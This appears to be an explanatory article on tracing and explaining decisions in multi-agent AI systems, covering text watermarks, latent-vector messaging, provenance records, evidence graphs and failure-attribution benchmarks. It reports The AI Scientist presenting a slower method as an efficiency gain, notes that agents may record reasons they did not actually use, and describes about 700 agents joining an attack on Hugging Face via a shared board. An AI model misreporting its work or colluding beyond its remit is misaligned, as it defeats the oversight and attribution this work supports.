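Sometimes there is no log, for example when someone has copied a report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* proposes marking the text itself, using a method called Implicit Execution Tracing that gives each agent a secret key. Each time the agent's model chooses a token, the key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens become slightly more likely. The change is too small to notice in a sentence but adds up over a longer passage.

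Someone with the keys can later slide a window along the text and calculate how well each stretch fits each agent's pattern. A change in the best-fitting agent marks where one agent's writing ends and another's begins.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* reports that the method assigned 94% to 96% of tokens to the right agent in tests with four to six agents. A simple classifier based on word use assigned 80% to 84% correctly, and two language models given the same task assigned 19% to 32%. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders hardly changed the results.

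The method recovers who wrote each passage and the order of the passages in the text, but this is much less than a trace because it doesn't show which agent informed which. It is also considerably less useful than an ordinary log with names for finding the agent responsible for a failure. Three existing methods named the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases when they had the original transcripts with the agents' names. Without the names, this fell to between 0% and 5%, and using the hidden signal raised it to only 22% to 26%.

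The tests used transcripts that kept each agent's own words. In the certificate pipeline, the writer produces all of the final text, so the signal would identify only the writer. "Reject: compliance risk" is also far too short to carry a statistical pattern. The method changes how the model picks its tokens, so a company that only sends prompts to another company's model usually couldn't use it.

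### Agents that exchange vectors instead of words

Some experimental systems have no readable messages to log. When a language model reads text, it computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token at every layer. It stores these in the KV cache and uses them when it writes. One agent can therefore pass its cache to another, which continues as if it had read the same text. *Agent Primitives* (2026) does this by joining the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own instructions. Both agents have to run on the same model because another model's keys and values would be incompatible.

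Other systems pass different parts of the model's internal state. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender passes vectors from its last layer, and the receiver takes them as input in place of words. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers 18 such methods.

Developers have good reasons to try this. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) reports early experiments in which its method was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text. It may also reduce the loss of facts between modules. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that an agent discards its internal state when it writes a message, but passing the cache preserves that state. If the records agent passed its cache to the analyst, the analyst would in effect have the whole certificate, including any sign that the date was hard to read, but the engineer would find only numbers in the trace.

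Saving the cache would also take a lot of storage. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, so a handoff of 10,000 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes. The same text takes up about 40 kilobytes. Saving the text that the sender read and the exact model version takes much less space, and anyone who needs the cache can rebuild it from them. That would show what the sender had read, but not what the receiver used from it.

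Researchers have only begun to read such messages. *HyLaT* (2026) studies agents that send both vectors and text. In the second round of an exchange, an agent producing new vectors paid most attention to the vectors the other agent had sent. In a plot of vectors from five datasets, the vectors were organised by task. The engineer might learn from this that a message concerned certificates, but not that the date was 3 March. The paper cautions that attention patterns are not causal explanations.

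Another approach is to replace the message and see what changes. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) examines LatentMAS, a system that passes caches between copies of the same model. The receiver gets the correct cache, one from a different question, one filled with zeros, or random numbers with similar statistics. If it answers just as well with the cache from another question, any benefit did not come from the facts in the correct cache. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) draws on recent tests of this kind to make a related point, that a message's presence, content and sender are separate properties. A company that sees better answers when its agents exchange vectors therefore can't assume that the analyst used the expiry date.

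*KVMARK* addresses the narrower problem of tampering. It proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that breaks if someone alters the cache on its way to the receiver. An intact mark would show that the analyst received what the records agent sent, but nobody could read the contents. For decisions that someone may have to explain, the company should also require a text message with the two dates, although the analyst may still have relied on something that was only in the vectors.

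### Received is not the same as used

Suppose the certificate pipeline uses only text and the company records everything in the first table. The trace shows that both dates reached the analyst and that it then wrote "made without a valid certificate". An analyst that flags every batch from this supplier, whatever the dates, could produce the same trace. Either analyst might cite the dates in its written reasoning, and as Wang points out, spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

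The engineer can still use the trace to set up a test. It records the analyst's full input and model version, so the engineer can change 3 March to 3 April, rerun the analyst several times and see whether it still flags the batch. A log of outputs alone would not contain enough to repeat the run.

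## Recording how each claim was inferred

The trace of the certificate run shows which messages reached the analyst. To explain the verdict, the company also needs a record of reasons, which lists each claim with the claims it depends on. W3C PROV can record that claim C came from claims A and B, but not whether C needs both or whether either would be enough. The company needs to know this as soon as someone finds a mistake in one of the dates.

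### Truth maintenance

Researchers worked on this problem in the 1970s for programs that reasoned with explicit rules. Such a program might draw several conclusions from an assumption that later turned out to be wrong. It then had to work out which conclusions to give up.

In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that stores one or more justifications with each belief. Each justification contains two lists of beliefs. A belief holds, or is "IN", if it has at least one justification where everything on the first list holds and nothing on the second list does. Otherwise it is "OUT". Doyle wanted these records to help explain a program's actions as well as revise its beliefs.

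In the certificate example, the first list for C would contain the two dates (A and B) and the premise that this certificate covers this batch (D). The second list would contain "the supplier renewed the certificate before 9 March". C is IN as long as no module reports a renewal. If one does, the system marks C as OUT, along with everything that relied on it, including the rejection. If the report turns out to concern a different certificate, the system withdraws the report and C is IN again, without any new reasoning by the analyst.

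A claim marked OUT lacks support, but it may still be true. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes a related distinction in logic between revising a belief and contracting it, which means removing it without asserting the opposite. If the production log proves unreliable, the company loses its reason to think the batch lacked a valid certificate, but the batch may still have lacked one.

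Doyle's system works with one set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) instead labels each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Suppose the archive agent also reports the expiry date, and call its report A′. The label for C then contains two sets, {A, B, D, E} and {A′, B, D, E}, where E is the assumption that nobody renewed the certificate. The quality manager can see that C still follows without the records agent's report but not without E. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as reasoning in several contexts at once. However, labels can become very large, because *n* assumptions have 2ⁿ possible subsets.

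The same idea now appears in work on language-model agents. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent's memory keep the source, version and reason behind each claim, because a changed premise can affect plans in other projects.

### Writing the reasons as a formula

Database researchers Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen developed a compact notation for such records in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). They attach a formula to each result of a database query. The formula multiplies two items if the result needed both, and adds them if either was enough. A semiring is a set of values that follow most of the usual rules of addition and multiplication but can't necessarily be subtracted or divided.

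If we leave out the assumptions D and E for simplicity, the record for C is A·B. When the archive agent also reports the expired certificate, the record becomes (A + A′)·B. If the company withdraws a report, we can find the effect on C by setting that report to 0 and the others to 1, with addition read as "or" and multiplication as "and".

| Withdrawn | Formula | Does C still have support? |
|---|---|---|
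| Nothing | (1 + 1)·1 = 1 | Yes |
| A | (0 + 1)·1 = 1 | Yes |
| A and A′ | (0 + 0)·1 = 0 | No |
| B | (1 + 1)·0 = 0 | No |

An auditor can use the same formula to answer other questions by redefining addition and multiplication. Suppose checking A takes 5 minutes, checking A′ takes 20 and checking B takes 10. If addition means "take the smaller" and multiplication means "add the times", the formula gives 5 + 10 = 15 minutes, the least time needed to confirm one complete set of reasons.

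The formula can also show a shared source. If both agents read the date from the same scan, S, then A is S·R and A′ is S·R′, where R and R′ are the two readings. The record for C becomes S·(R + R′)·B, so C can still be derived if either reading is lost, but not if the scan is lost.

However, A·B shows only that C needed both facts, and not the step that combines them.

### Proofs from several reasoners

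Inference Web, which Deborah McGuinness and Paulo Pinheiro da Silva developed at Stanford in the early 2000s, also recorded the inference step. They wanted to explain answers that several reasoning programs had produced together, which is close to the problem of cross-agent inference.

Each program wrote its reasoning in a shared format, the Proof Markup Language. An entry contained a conclusion and one or more ways of reaching it. For each, the entry listed the premises, the rule and the program that applied the rule. A conclusion taken directly from a document had a link to its source instead of premises. Every entry had its own web address, so one program could use another's conclusion as a premise, and a reader could follow the proof across both. Other tools shortened the proof into an explanation and let the reader ask for more detail.

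In this format, the entry for C would list A and B as premises, "a certificate is invalid after its expiry date" as the rule, and the analyst as the reasoner. The entries for A and B would point to the other two agents and their files. This would close the inference gap if the quality manager saw the entry for C.

The approach works well when a program applies explicit rules, because the program can record each rule as it applies it. A later collaboration with IBM extended the format to text analysis by treating steps such as recognising a name in a document as inferences. A language model has no list of rules to copy from, so it has to compose the entry itself.

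### Measuring whether a claim can be traced

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) want to make such records standard for deep research agents, which search the literature and write reports. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, they describe a case without such records, in which a system called The AI Scientist was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more computing operations and 18% more time. The system still reported the result as improved efficiency. The logs contained the code and results but not the reason for that interpretation, and independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had gone wrong.

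Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting links also have a strength between 0 and 1. They define four measures of how easily someone can audit the result.

| Measure | Calculation | In the certificate example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources | C has a path to both files |
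| Provenance soundness | Share of cited sources that entail the claim citing them | Neither file entails C alone |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the system reports | The output mentions it if the issuer's register gives another expiry date |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to check a claim | Time needed to check both dates and the step between them |

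The definition of soundness is poorly suited to cross-agent inference because it tests each source separately. The certificate doesn't mention the batch, and the production log doesn't mention the certificate. Under a strict test, C would therefore score 0 out of 2 for soundness, even if the two files together fully justified it. The test should instead be whether the premises together support the claim.

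Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort by counting the steps and sources behind a claim. This would save the cost of a human study, but it could reward a system for leaving steps out. A record that goes from two files to "compliance risk" in one vague step would look easier to audit than one that includes the date comparison.

They illustrate three of the measures with a worked example about whether looking up documents makes a language model more accurate. An opaque system scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, while one with an explicit graph scores 1 on all three. These figures show how the formulas work and don't come from a test of real agents. No one timed experts checking the claims either, which would be the most direct evidence of a better explanation.

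### Three kinds of link from data to conclusion

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang et al., 2026) trains an agent to build this kind of graph while it analyses data. The agent works by writing short pieces of Python code. The graph has three kinds of link.

| Link | Connects | Who records it | In the certificate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Data to data | Software, by examining the code | The two dates give a difference of six days |
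| Grounding | Data to a claim | The agent, using a value from the code | "The certificate expired 6 days before production" |
| Derivation | Claims to a new claim | The agent, with a written reason | "The supplier made the batch without a valid certificate" |

To ground a claim, the agent writes a sentence with a gap and names the variable that fills it. The software inserts the value and rejects any sentence without a gap, so the agent cannot type in a number from memory. But the words around the value can still be wrong. The agent could put 3 March into the sentence "The certificate was issued on {date}", and the software would accept it even if the certificate was issued on a different day.

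To record a derivation, the agent lists the earlier claims it relies on, states the conclusion and gives a reason. It then marks its final claims, and the software follows the links backwards to collect everything they depend on. In one example, the agent must decide which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A has 120 units, uses 30 a day and must wait six days for a delivery, so it will run out two days before the delivery arrives. The other two have enough stock to last until theirs. A reader can trace the recommendation to these calculations and check each one.

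Jin and colleagues tested the agent, based on a small model with 8 billion parameters, on four collections of data-analysis tasks. They measured its answer quality and grounding rate. To calculate the grounding rate, one language model splits each answer into single claims, and another judges whether the evidence the system provides is enough to support each one.

| System | Overall answer score | Grounding rate |
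|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph, 8 billion parameters | 73.7 | 87.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus with a Python tool | 73.2 | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with a Python tool | 72.0 | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriGraph's base model, with a Python tool | 62.4 | 59.5% |

VeriGraph's answers were about as good as those of the much larger models, and the judge could find support for more of its claims. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison, because VeriGraph's answers come directly from the claims in its graph, while the judge had to find support for the other systems' answers in excerpts from long transcripts.

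The grounding rate also has to be read alongside the answer score. When Jin and colleagues left out the training on complete tasks, the grounding rate rose to 95.0% but the answer score fell to 37.8. That version supported its claims but usually failed to solve the problem. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether the graphs help a reader understand or check an answer. On research reports, a language-model judge gave VeriGraph 3.3 out of 5 for content, compared with at least 4.5 for models that answered without a tool. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's preference for free prose.

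An assumption with no data behind it, such as E, has no obvious place in VeriGraph. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) gives assumptions their own type of entry. A language model drafts the argument, and a program rejects any claim that has neither evidence nor a label marking it as an assumption that needs human approval. If the analyst listed E, someone at the company would have to accept that nobody had looked for a renewal before the rejection became official. But the program can't detect an assumption the model never lists, and Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples, not a test on real cases.

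### Working from a shared graph

VeriGraph builds its graph with one agent, whereas in *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) several agents carry out machine-learning research using a graph as their shared workspace. The graph follows a fixed sequence from a problem to a gap in earlier work, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. The sequence can branch, so several findings can support one claim.

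An inspector, also a language model, looks for links that do not make sense. In one run, the gap concerned overly complicated classifiers, but the hypothesis was about how a model distributes its attention. The experiment had run without errors, so checking each stage separately would have found nothing wrong. The inspector identified the hypothesis as the earliest weak point, and other agents rewrote the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim in that order. If a repair creates more weak points or breaks a valid chain, the system returns to an earlier version. It writes the paper only when every claim it intends to keep has a valid chain.

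Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research systems that used the same language model.

| System | Claims with support in the run's records | Reported values that match the records |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27.0% | 53.0% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.2% |

EviGraph also scored 86.5% for overall research quality on 25 machine-learning topics, compared with about 60% for each of the others. The share of supported claims is closer to a measure of explanation than the quality score, because it tests whether the paper's statements follow from what the system did. The judge looked for an experiment and a recorded result, and did not accept a link in the graph as evidence.

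Still, 62% of the claims in EviGraph's papers failed this test, even though the system is supposed to write only from validated chains. Ren and colleagues point out that the count includes broad and implicit claims that are hard to trace to a particular result. Some unsupported claims may also have entered when the system turned the graph into prose. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the graph, because Ren and colleagues did not test the system with individual parts removed. They thought the parts were too closely connected for the results to be easy to interpret.

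### Claims that lose part of their support

When an early item changes, EviGraph regenerates the later items that depend on it. This is safe but can be wasteful. If the records agent's copy of the date proved wrong, for example, the archive agent's copy would be enough to keep C. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for research agents that stores each claim with one or more alternative sets of evidence. A claim stands as long as every item in at least one of its sets still holds. For C, the sets are {A, B} and {A′, B}, which are the two products in A·B + A′·B.

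Each piece of evidence has a level: 0 if an agent has only proposed it, 1 if it has been accepted, and 2 if its provenance has passed at least one check and failed none. A set is only as strong as its weakest member, and the claim takes the level of its best set:

level(C) = max over complete sets (min over the members of each set).

Suppose A is only proposed because the scan is smudged, A′ is accepted, and B has passed its checks. The set {A, B} has level 0 and {A′, B} has level 1, so C has level 1. The ledger uses these levels to give each claim one of five states:

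- **Unsupported:** the claim's level is 0, so its best set contains evidence that is only proposed.
- **Supported:** the level is 1.
- **Verified:** the level is 2.
- **Contested:** the claim has a complete set of evidence, but there is also evidence against it.
- **Stale:** the claim has lost evidence it needs, and no complete set remains.

C remains supported if the company withdraws A, but becomes stale if it withdraws B. The ledger then blocks any sentence in the paper that depends on C. The label "verified" is weaker than it sounds, because the checks cover things like whether a file has changed and whether a program finished running, so an unchanged copy of a smudged scan could pass.

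In a test with 815 artificial changes, the ledger found every claim that had lost its support. A version that stored each piece of evidence as a separate link found only 20.5%. The test's design largely determined this difference, since separate links can't record that a claim needs two items together. A simplified reconstruction of EviGraph's approach also found every unsupported claim, but it wrongly flagged 30.3% of the claims that still had an alternative set of evidence.

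Kumar and colleagues' more useful result is about mistakes in the recorded links. They introduced different kinds of mistakes, withdrew some evidence, and counted how many sentences stayed in the paper after losing their support.

| Mistake in the record | Unsupported sentences left in place | What it could do to C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | A·B |
| 5% of links missing | 17.2% | A·B becomes A, so C survives the loss of B |
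| False links added at a rate of 10% | 23.4% | A·B becomes A·B + W, so the batch's weight, W, keeps C in place |
| Every joint requirement split into separate links | 57.1% | A·B becomes A + B, so either date keeps C in place |

A few wrong links therefore do a lot of damage, although the percentages depend on the mix of claims in the artificial data. How often real agents would make these mistakes is unknown. Kumar and colleagues also replayed 13 real corrections to scientific software, including one that changed a predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.21. Each time, the system correctly withdrew support for the affected claim and later restored it, but the developers had written the links themselves.

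The older designs would have done just as well at identifying the affected claims. In another test with 3,600 changes, programs in the style of Doyle and de Kleer identified exactly the right items every time, while the ledger did so in 3,551 cases. The ledger mainly adds a protected history and a way to save either all the changes caused by a correction or none of them.

These results measure only whether the ledger updates a record correctly once someone has supplied the right links. They don't measure whether it improves explanations, or even answers. Kumar and colleagues have designed a study in which 15 to 30 people would look for faulty evidence with and without the ledger, but they have not yet run it.

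### Reasons the model did not use

The main objection to all the newer systems is that a language model writes the most important links itself. In a rule-based program, the rule that produces a conclusion also supplies its justification, so the recorded reason is the one the program used. A language model, however, can write a conclusion for one reason and list different premises as its justification.

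VeriGraph's warehouse example shows how this could happen. The agent's code stored the name of the highest-risk warehouse in a variable before the agent recorded any claims. The agent then recorded three claims about Warehouse A and derived the recommendation from them. The derivation is sound, but the agent may instead have read the answer from the variable, which is not among the recorded premises.

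Systems can reduce the problem by making agents depend on the record. VeriGraph hides all but the five most recent tool results from the agent, so an agent that needs an older result has to rely on a recorded claim or run the code again. But the agent can see up to 30 recent claims at a time, plus any it has marked as final, and it may use one without listing it.

One reply to the objection is to check that each link's conclusion follows from its premises (entailment). During VeriGraph's training, a separate language model receives the question, the premises, the conclusion and the written reason for each derivation, and judges only whether the step is valid, regardless of the final answer. Such a check would reject a link from A alone to C, because an expiry date doesn't show when the supplier made the batch. A strict check would also reject a link from A and B to C without D and E, so the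 analyst would have to state both assumptions.

The analyst can also use the check to remove unnecessary premises. If they list the batch's weight along with everything C needs, C still follows, so the link passes. Repeating the check without the weight would show that C does not need it.

But an entailment check tests whether the premises support a claim, not whether they led the analyst to make it. An analyst that flags every batch from this supplier regardless of dates could record the same premises and the same reason as one that compares the dates. The checker would receive identical text from both and approve both links, so only a rerun with a changed date could distinguish them.

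The check can also reject an honest record. If the analyst that ignores the dates wrote "I flagged this batch because of the supplier", the check would reject it, because the supplier's name does not show that the certificate had expired. An agent trained to pass such checks could therefore learn to write better reasons without using them. VeriGraph's training carries this risk because it rewards links that pass, and Jin and colleagues did not test whether the agent used the premises it recorded.

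The company should still run the check, because a conclusion that does not follow from its stated premises needs attention whatever the cause. It should also label each link as either traced by software or reported by an agent and approved by a checker.

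## Reconstructing missing links from logs

Suppose the company kept no record of reasons, and a month after the rejection the supplier proves that its certificate was still valid when it made the batch. The engineer has a log of what each module wrote and must work out which module caused the run to fail, and at which step. Researchers call this task failure attribution.

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. The usual target is therefore the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define it with a variable *Z*, which is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If *τ* is the original run and *τ*ₜ is the same run with step *t* corrected, step *t* is decisive when

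*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*ₜ) = 0.

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one is the target. This is a simple counterfactual test, without the refinements found in theories of actual causation.

In the supplier's case, suppose the certificate says 3 April and the records agent misread it as 3 March. Correcting either the misreading or the analyst's false conclusion would have saved the run, but the analyst reasoned properly from the dates it had. Choosing the earliest step attributes the failure to the misreading.

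### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, one for each question, and their 126 runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the systems.

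The benchmark tests three ways of asking a language model for the culprit:

- **Whole log:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

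The table shows the results for GPT-4o, averaged over both kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent at fault, because the model could compare what all the agents did. It was worse than chance for finding the faulty step, probably because models have trouble picking out one detail in a long text. The step-by-step method was better at finding the step, but it can stop at a harmless early mistake before reading the rest. On the longest logs, all three methods found the exact step in close to 0% of cases.

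The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the agent that made decisive errors most often. This could help a developer decide which module to improve, but the engineer could not use it to find out what happened to one batch.

### Accuracy in 2026

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and both models and methods have improved since. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) compared their own method, also called CoLFA, with up to ten others on newer models. They gave every method the correct answer to the original question on Who&When, but not on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. CoLFA found the exact step most often in all five comparisons.

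| CoLFA's results | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 64.7% | 44.6% |
| Who&When, GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 21.8% |
| LongRCA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Exact-step accuracy on Who&When has roughly tripled since the first tests but is still below 50%. Long runs are much harder. On LongRCA, CoLFA's answer was on average about 35 steps from the labelled step.

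A newer model is not enough by itself. With the original whole-log prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in 40% of the short runs but in only 2 of the 58 from Magentic-One. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, replacing the original prompt with CoLFA's instructions raised accuracy across all the Who&When runs from 17.4% to 37.0% with the same complete logs. Selecting and organising the log entries raised it further to 44.6%. In each of the four main comparisons, CoLFA beat the most accurate rival by only two to three percentage points, but it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

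### Symptoms far from their causes

A log lists steps in the order they happened, which separates related entries. An agent's instructions may be twenty entries above its reply, with other agents' work in between. An error and the failure it causes may also be far apart in the log because of the delay that Zhu and colleagues described.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Who&When in which a user wanted to know how much money they could make by collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. After one agent tried several times to find a price and failed, a validation agent used an assumed price. It later noted that someone should check Wikipedia again, but the run ended with an answer based on the assumption. The decisive error was the assumed price, but someone reading the log in order could easily blame the earlier failed searches, and someone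 working back from the wrong answer could blame the last agent.

Xia and colleagues found that their methods most often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run. They suggest this happens because earlier mistakes first become visible there. These agents were also among the most common actual causes of failure, so ignoring them wouldn't solve the problem.

An investigator who has found the right part of the log may still not know which side of a handoff failed. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a task with a five-minute walking limit, where the violation became visible at step 19. The coordinating agent could have given an incomplete instruction at step 14, or the browsing agent could have failed to follow the instruction at step 16. The investigator has to compare the two steps directly to decide which.

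### Building a graph before naming a culprit

The paper's method, CHIEF, turns the log into a graph with three levels: subtasks, the agents that worked on each subtask, and each agent's steps. A language model divides the log into subtasks and summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and produced. It then adds links within each level, including links between steps where one used the other's output.

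CHIEF searches this graph from the top down. For each subtask, the model writes a description of a correct result, including the goal and the evidence it requires. It compares these descriptions with what happened, starting from the last subtask, and examines agents and steps only in subtasks whose results did not match. If a suspect step received valid input and produced a wrong result, the error began there. Otherwise, CHIEF follows the data back to the step that first corrupted it. It rules out any step whose mistake a later step corrected.

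The CHIEF paper reports finding the exact step in 29% of the Magentic-One runs and 52% of the others. When Luo and colleagues reran the method with two different models, the figures were 10% to 14% and 37% to 41%. CHIEF also relies on worked solutions to divide up tasks. It takes them from GAIA and AssistantBench, the two question collections that Who&When draws on. A company may not have such solutions for its own tasks. One that checks certificates, for example, would have to write them.

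CoLFA instead creates links with fixed rules and uses a language model only for the final judgement. One rule links each step to the latest earlier step in which another agent gave work to the agent taking that step. If there is none, it links to the latest earlier step that mentions that agent by name. Another rule links steps that share distinctive content, such as a number, an identifier or a quotation. It excludes content that appears in the original question or in more than about a quarter of the log's entries.

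In the certificate log, "3 March" could link the records agent to the analyst, but the word "certificate" is too common to link anything. As with AgentTrails, the date cannot create a link if the analyst leaves it out. The link would then depend on the assignment rule.

CoLFA follows the links backwards from the final result. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the result, the linked steps by whichever other agent acted last, and any steps by the remaining agents that link directly to these. The model reads the selected steps in detail, along with a short outline of the whole run. It must choose the decisive step from this selection, so it cannot identify that step if the rules leave it out.

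On the multi-agent runs in LongRCA, the selection contained the decisive error considerably more often than the same number of steps from the end of the log. But this does not show that each link is right, because shared text does not prove that one step used another, and Luo and colleagues did not score the links themselves.

### Tracing the misread date

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error changes as it passes through a run. Its method, EMFA, is the closest of these methods to an explanation because it describes the path from the error to the result as well as the starting point. The table applies EMFA to a longer version of the certificate run. The supplier made the batch on 9 March and the certificate was valid until 3 April, so the company should have accepted the batch.

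| Step | Module | Log entry | What happened to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records agent | The certificate expired on 3 March | Introduced |
| 2 | Logistics agent | The batch was made on 9 May | A separate error, introduced |
| 3 | Pricing agent | The price is 4% higher than last year | Not relevant |
| 4 | Logistics agent | Correction: the batch was made on 9 March | The separate error, corrected |
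| 5 | Analyst | The supplier made the batch without a valid certificate | The wrong date becomes a wrong conclusion |
| 6 | Writer | Reject: compliance risk | Passed on and now visible |

EMFA would reach these labels, and then a verdict, as follows:

1. It works out from the task what a correct answer requires, and finds the step where the failure became visible. Here that is step 6.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which others.
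3. It traces the information backwards from step 6. The writer used the analyst's conclusion, which used the two dates, and the corrected production date leads back to step 2. Nothing leads to the price, so step 3 drops out.
4. It goes through the remaining steps in order, and a language model labels where each error began, spread, changed or ended.
5. It selects up to two suspects from this path, giving priority to the earliest error that nobody corrected. It can add up to two more from places where agents kept repeating the same failed action, but there are none here.
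6. The model judges whether correcting each suspect would have prevented the failure. Correcting step 1 would have, because the analyst would then have compared 9 March with 3 April.

Using GPT-4o and without being given the correct answers, EMFA found the exact step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the others. Its overall rate of about 45% is similar to CoLFA's with newer models and the correct answers. Three newer models did worse than GPT-4o when Liao and colleagues used them in EMFA, so the prompts may suit GPT-4o better. EMFA also does not rerun the system, so its final check is only a model's prediction of what would have happened.

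To label step 1 as an error, the model also needs the date on the certificate, 3 April. If the log contains only what the modules wrote, nothing in it contradicts "3 March". Even if the engineer knows that the rejection was wrong, the cause could equally be a wrong production date or a renewal that nobody looked for. EMFA could still trace the path from both dates to the verdict, but could not identify which date was false.

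### What each module's inputs add

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much investigators lose when they see only outputs. They reviewed the Who&When logs, which omit the agents' inputs, and concluded that a developer could not reliably find the source of the failure in at least 21% of them. They then built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. It includes the instructions and messages each module received, and a description of the task and the system.

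The table shows how well a language-model agent found the source of the failure when it could search the trace and knew the correct answer to the task.

| What the investigator has | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and the description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All three | 66% | 30% |

Adding only the modules' inputs or only their descriptions helped little, but adding both nearly doubled accuracy in identifying the exact step. This makes sense because an investigator needs the inputs to see what a module had to work with and the description to know what its job was. Letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy only to 33%. Without the correct answer or reruns, accuracy was 26%.

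In the certificate case, the records agent's input would include the certificate's text, so the engineer could compare "3 April" in the file with "3 March" in the message and find the misreading in a minute. However, 30% is still low for an investigator with a nearly complete trace, and someone still has to connect the evidence after the inputs are recorded.

### Influence among 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through a shared message board during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research reconstructed which agents had influenced which others.

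They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. The reconstruction had four main parts:

1. **Estimating times.** The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen the time, for example after running a command that prints the date, and spread the other actions evenly between them.
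2. **Finding important messages.** For each section of a transcript, the model picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. A message counted as read only if the agent did something in response.
3. **Matching writers and readers.** The investigators used identifiers in the messages to connect the agent that wrote a message with the agents that read it.
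4. **Scoring influence.** The model rated each reading from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it was doing. When adding up influence, the investigators squared the ratings, so a 5 counted as 25 and a 2 as only 4.

The second and fourth parts help distinguish messages the agent used from those it only received, because the agent's reasoning and next actions gave some evidence of whether a message influenced it.

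One example is the spread of personal mailboxes, where agents could leave messages for each other. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and another created one about five hours later. METR thinks the second agent had the idea independently, because in its reasoning it described a practical problem with the board and proposed a mailbox as a new way to solve it. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox and decided in its reasoning to follow the new convention, so METR counted this as copying. Judging by the times alone, each agent would have seemed to copy the one before.

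The investigators could also follow influence through several handoffs. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out many assignments, which other agents often divided and passed on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that led back to this coordinator.

METR tested parts of the method. When it hid a known time and estimated it from the surrounding ones, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, although some could be hours off where known times were rare. For 100 randomly chosen messages, it found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in another six. These tests support the times and the authorship, but not the influence ratings. Checking the ratings would require rerunning an agent without the message, and METR had no access to the main model involved.

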